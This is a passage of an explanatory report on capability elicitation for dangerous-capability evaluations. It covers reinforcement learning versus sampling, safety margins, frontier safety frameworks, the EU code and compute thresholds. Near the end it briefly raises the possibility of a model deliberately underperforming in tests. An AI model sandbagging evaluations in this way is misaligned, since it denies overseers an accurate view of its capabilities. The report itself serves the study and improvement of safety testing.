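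Testing component skills can be misleading as well. Some models in the study were trained on the adding operation only inside combined problems. They almost always failed at it on its own, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. An evaluator who expects a dangerous ability to show up first in tests of its parts could likewise miss it.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

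*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that, with ordinary models, it is hard to know whether a new behaviour was absent before post-training, very unlikely, or already in the pretraining data. Researchers therefore use artificial tasks, where they control everything the model has seen.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual operations on strings and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine two of them. The model could then handle unseen combinations, including longer ones. It could also combine operations in a different task if it already knew the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

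*Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited effect on a task in which a model had to solve several algebra problems in a chain, carrying each result forward to the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

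The Gemma and Qwen results suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if reinforcement learning builds new combinations only when the model occasionally produces one by chance. Some training methods relax this condition. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach a base model behaviour it would almost never produce, provided the reward is accurate and gives credit for partial progress.

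A model that has learned to chain skills can solve problems that the original model would practically never solve. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model trained on an artificial language solved problems that its pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Calling this "making existing abilities more reliable" because the base model's success rate was above zero would stretch the phrase to cover almost any change, and evaluators could no longer use it to judge what to expect.

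#### More realistic tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might overcome the limits they found. There is now some evidence for both. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, among other works as evidence that training can uncover behaviour the base model does not show under extensive sampling.

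*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it solves stays flat or falls. During ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others that the base model had solved. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

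The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on when it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Applying it after fine-tuning the same checkpoints on examples led to ordinary sharpening. However, 32 attempts is too few to distinguish new abilities from ones the model already had but rarely showed.

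The evidence from agents is more relevant to dangerous tasks. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of times an agent could interact with its environment. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained model stayed ahead as attempts increased. This may be because a task with many steps requires a series of good decisions, each depending on the last, and a base model very rarely makes them all in one attempt.

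Reinforcement learning has clearer limits when a problem requires a completely different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found that it improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found the same limit for programs that simulate moving objects. A trained model could combine skills it had learned but could not handle qualitatively new kinds of motion.

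The claim that reinforcement learning (RL) only makes existing abilities more reliable fits many mathematics experiments fairly well, but it is too strong as a general rule. Power sampling supports the claim when it matches an RL-trained model, because the base model reached the same score without that training. If power sampling falls short, the difference could be due to a new ability or to an existing one that power sampling can't elicit.

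### Two opposite conclusions about safety

If safety tuning leaves a model's abilities unchanged, one could conclude that it does no harm to test the model only after tuning. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that tuning protects nobody because the dangerous ability is still there. Both conclusions depend less on whether tuning adds abilities than on whether it removes or hides them.

#### "It is harmless to test after safety tuning"

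For this to be true, the tuning must not lower the model's score on the dangerous task, or the evaluator must be able to correct for the effect. GPT-4's nearly equal exam averages before and after tuning are not evidence of this for dangerous tasks, where refusals can decide the result. For example, GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level for laboratory knowledge only when refusals counted as correct answers.

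Testing after safety tuning can work if evaluators use a version of the model without refusals, or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. It then has an advantage over earlier testing because it covers any abilities that post-training added.

#### "Safety tuning protects nothing"

This argument holds only if people who want to misuse the model can afford to reach the ability and no other safeguard stops them. It is largely right about refusals in open-weight models, because a little fine-tuning can remove them. It is much weaker for a model that people can use only through a company's service, because an ability can remain in the weights without being available to a particular user.

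Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished programs, not the work of finding them. Their finding that such short programs unlocked so much performance therefore gives the stronger view less support than it might seem to. A short program can still be hard to find, just as a four-digit PIN contains only about 13 bits of information but is hard to guess in three tries.

They suggest applying their measure to open-weight releases. If a model's weights hardly shorten the program needed for a dangerous task, releasing them hardly makes the task easier. This would be a better measure of protection than asking whether the ability "remains", but it is difficult in practice because it requires estimating how long the program would be without any model.

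The two conclusions also conflict in practice. The easier it is to undo safety tuning, the less a developer can rely on a test that leaves the model's refusals in place.

#### Testing only the base model

If a developer instead tests the base model and finds it safe, later training could still change the result. Assuming otherwise requires the strong version of the claim about reasoning, and the evidence is against it. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma would have scored zero on problems that it later solved almost half the time. Power sampling would probably not have helped, because correct answers were too rare for the sampler to find.

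Testing only the base model can therefore understate risk even if the evaluator uses the best available sampler. The error is likely to be largest for long tasks that use tools, where reinforcement learning seems to add the most. A developer who tests a base model early needs to test the model again after post-training.

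## Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe things a model might do, or help someone do, that would significantly raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

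To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to argue that the model is below the threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call the claim that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability an inability argument. Such an argument can form part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as something the company is still working towards.

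In practice, the developer turns the threshold into a test with a pass mark and compares the model's score with that mark. The argument then assumes that the measured score is close to what someone misusing the model could achieve. An elicitation gap undermines that assumption, because the main evidence that a model can't do something is that evaluators tried to get it to do so and failed.

### An example of a safety margin

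In a hypothetical example, a developer's threshold is 60% on a test of a dangerous ability, and its new model scores 45%. The developer expects better prompts, tools and sampling methods to add 10 to 20 points later, so it adds a safety margin to the measured score.

| Margin | Score with margin | Verdict | Highest measured score that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | Below the threshold | Just under 60% |
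| 10 points | 55% | Below the threshold | Just under 50% |
| 15 points | 60% | At the threshold | Just under 45% |
| 20 points | 65% | Above the threshold | Just under 40% |

The developer forecasts an improvement of 10 to 20 points, and an improvement of more than 15 would put the model over the threshold. If every improvement in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the model will turn out to be over the threshold.

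Whether that chance is acceptable depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose missing a dangerous model would be nine times as harmful as adding unnecessary safeguards. The developer should then add the safeguards whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold is above 10%, where the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Under the same forecast, a model would have to score 41% or less to avoid the safeguards.

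More elicitation can make it clearer whether the model will reach the threshold. Suppose the developer spends another two weeks improving its methods, raises the score to 52%, and now expects later methods to add only 2 to 6 points. The forecast becomes 54% to 58%, entirely below the threshold. If the same work had raised the score to 58%, the forecast would be 60% to 64%, and the model would need the safeguards.

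The right margin also depends on what the evaluators have already tried. On MATH500, power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved far more on naive sampling than on low-temperature sampling. A developer must therefore justify its margin for each test and level of elicitation effort.

OpenAI first judged that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in September 2026 that the model did reach it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

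### What frameworks and rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the risk that a model helps people make weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may also indicate what other governments will expect.

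Developers that sign the code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI's framework has a similar standard, under which its tests should "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". The table compares the two documents' provisions on elicitation.

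| Issue | EU code | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safety measures, as appropriate | Evaluators use a version that almost never refuses |
| Inference budget | Adequate for long and repeated runs, with no figure | Highest-capability settings, with no figure |
| Decoding method | Not named | Not named |
| Base checkpoint | Not named | Not named, though a checkpoint from development may be covered |
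| Fine-tuning | Listed as an example | Expected if the weights will be released |
| Possible under-elicitation | Safety margin must allow for it, with no size given | Results count as a lower bound, with no margin given |

Neither document would require an evaluator to use power sampling on a base model. The code could later require it indirectly, because it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. If researchers showed that a sampler revealed more dangerous capability than existing methods, signatories might have to use it without any change to the text. Researchers have not yet shown this for power sampling.

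The code calls for giving evaluators much of what they would need to try power sampling. They should have access, as appropriate, to a model's raw outputs, including the logits from which it computes token probabilities. They should also have enough time, and the code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

Omitting base checkpoints matters little if a company only offers a finished model through its own service, but it matters more if the company also publishes a base checkpoint. The code's definition of a model may cover a published base checkpoint, because it includes versions of the most advanced models with few or no safety measures, but a developer could reasonably be unsure.

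OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, also treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. It says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. In the invented example, this policy would lead to extra safeguards because the forecast reaches 65%.

If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, its *Preparedness Framework* ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models that it fine-tunes or distils from that one, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If elicitation underestimated the original model's capability, the error could therefore affect decisions about its successors. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that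 the framework may soon change.

Developers may do more than these documents specify. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes that Anthropic used flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and reported pass@5 results for some weapons-related tests. Both practices help show how performance depends on the inference budget.

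### Whether outsiders can check the verdict

To check a developer's verdict, an outsider needs to know how much risk the developer accepts and how it chose its margin. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks rarely provide this information. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

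The study scored written commitments, so a company with a low score may still elicit its models' capabilities thoroughly. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But some of the shortfall looks avoidable, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Vague commitments are also hard to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer that promises an "appropriate" margin could defend either 10 or 20 points in the invented example, even though the two margins lead to opposite verdicts.

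METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report shows that a judgment of low risk can depend mainly on capability estimates. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the models were more capable than the tests suggested, the main reason for judging the risk to be low would no longer hold.

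Power sampling by outsiders barely affects that conclusion, because the review covered what models might do of their own accord, under whatever settings Anthropic uses. An elicitation gap would matter if Anthropic gave its models much larger token budgets in daily work than in tests, or if a model deliberately underperformed in tests.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Some rules use training computation, measured in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), as a rough proxy for capability. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The threshold helps to decide which developers have to run evaluations, so a dangerous model below it might go untested. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter say they expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies,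 and warn that the threshold may soon stop working as intended.

Better sampling could weaken rules that limit training compute, because it improves performance without more training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines this problem for an international agreement proposed by MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP.

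Karan and Du's result is most relevant to the limit on post-training. A developer that could not run much reinforcement learning might use a sampler instead, though this would probably recover much of the missing gain only on short problems like those in MATH500.

#### How much inference can replace training

Ruiloba Portilla estimates, from scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

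Those figures differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude than 1.4. They count tokens rather than compute. Models trained with less compute are often smaller and use less computation per token, so the substitution may require a smaller increase in inference compute than in tokens. Both numbers still fit Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

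If the 1.4 figure applied to power sampling, using nine times as many tokens would improve performance about as much as using five times as much training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, could then perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only an illustration, because the 1.4 figure does not come from power sampling, and power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME.

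Inference can't replace training indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla found that in every release period, performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. However, the number of tokens models could use before their performance levelled off has generally grown over time.

The amount of inference compute needed to make up for less training compute also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests, so a training-compute threshold may still work fairly well for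 the most demanding dangerous tasks.

A regulator could account for inference compute by lowering the training-compute threshold. To cover inference that substitutes for a fivefold increase in training compute, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but this would bring in many more models, most of them probably harmless.

Developers can also use extra inference to generate good answers and then train another model on them. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious concern for compute thresholds, although the evidence is circumstantial. A rule that counts only the final training run would miss the compute used to generate the answers.

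#### Measuring the base model directly

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, log-perplexity, in November 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged over tokens, so lower values are better. Developers would compare their base models' log-perplexity, agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not exceed those limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers log-perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

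Log-perplexity is attractive for thresholds because evaluators calculate it from the probabilities a model gives to existing text, so the result does not depend on the sampler or on skill in elicitation. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a FLOP count misses. But it doesn't show how much capability a sampler or reinforcement learning could elicit from the model, and Chen and colleagues' work on coverage suggests that it poorly predicts the results of repeated attempts.

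Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes it misleading to compare their average log-perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 700. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens, its average is 0.70. If the other divides it into 1,250 tokens, its average is 0.56, and it appears to be a much better predictor. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

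### The case against requiring ever more elicitation

If every elicitation result is a lower bound, evaluators could always be asked to do more, and the most obvious objection is cost. At AISI's average of $10 per run, ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises would cost about $7,100. Multiplying the tokens by 40 for power sampling would raise this to roughly $284,000. A leading company could afford that, but a small developer or an independent evaluator might not. Scores on AISI's hacking tests also kept rising with the budget, so there is no natural place to stop.

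Delay may be a bigger problem for large companies. The code's 20 business days are four weeks, and a company may release several updates in a few months. OpenAI says advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training. It therefore relies mainly on automated tests, which it can run on every model covered by its framework, and uses slower studies to check those tests.

Extreme elicitation can also make a test less informative. If evaluators use methods that no plausible attacker could match, such as a thousand attempts checked against an answer key, harmless models may cross the threshold along with dangerous ones. The resulting safeguards have drawbacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, and stricter filters can block legitimate research.

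These objections justify a limit, but not a low one, because attackers may have more time than evaluators and can use methods published after the test. A sensible limit would be based on a specific description of the attacker. The code already has one for protecting model weights from theft, which describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description for misuse could state whether the attacker has the weights, can fine-tune them, and can tell which answers are right.

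Evaluators could then include power sampling in the test only if the attacker described could use it and had no better method. Reporting scores at several inference budgets, as AISI recommends, would let readers consider attackers with different resources.

The safety margin would still have to cover methods nobody has invented yet. OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, so it can use a smaller margin for a model it can restrict or withdraw. A developer can't withdraw published weights, which is one reason Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make worst-case testing before release a research priority for open-weight models.
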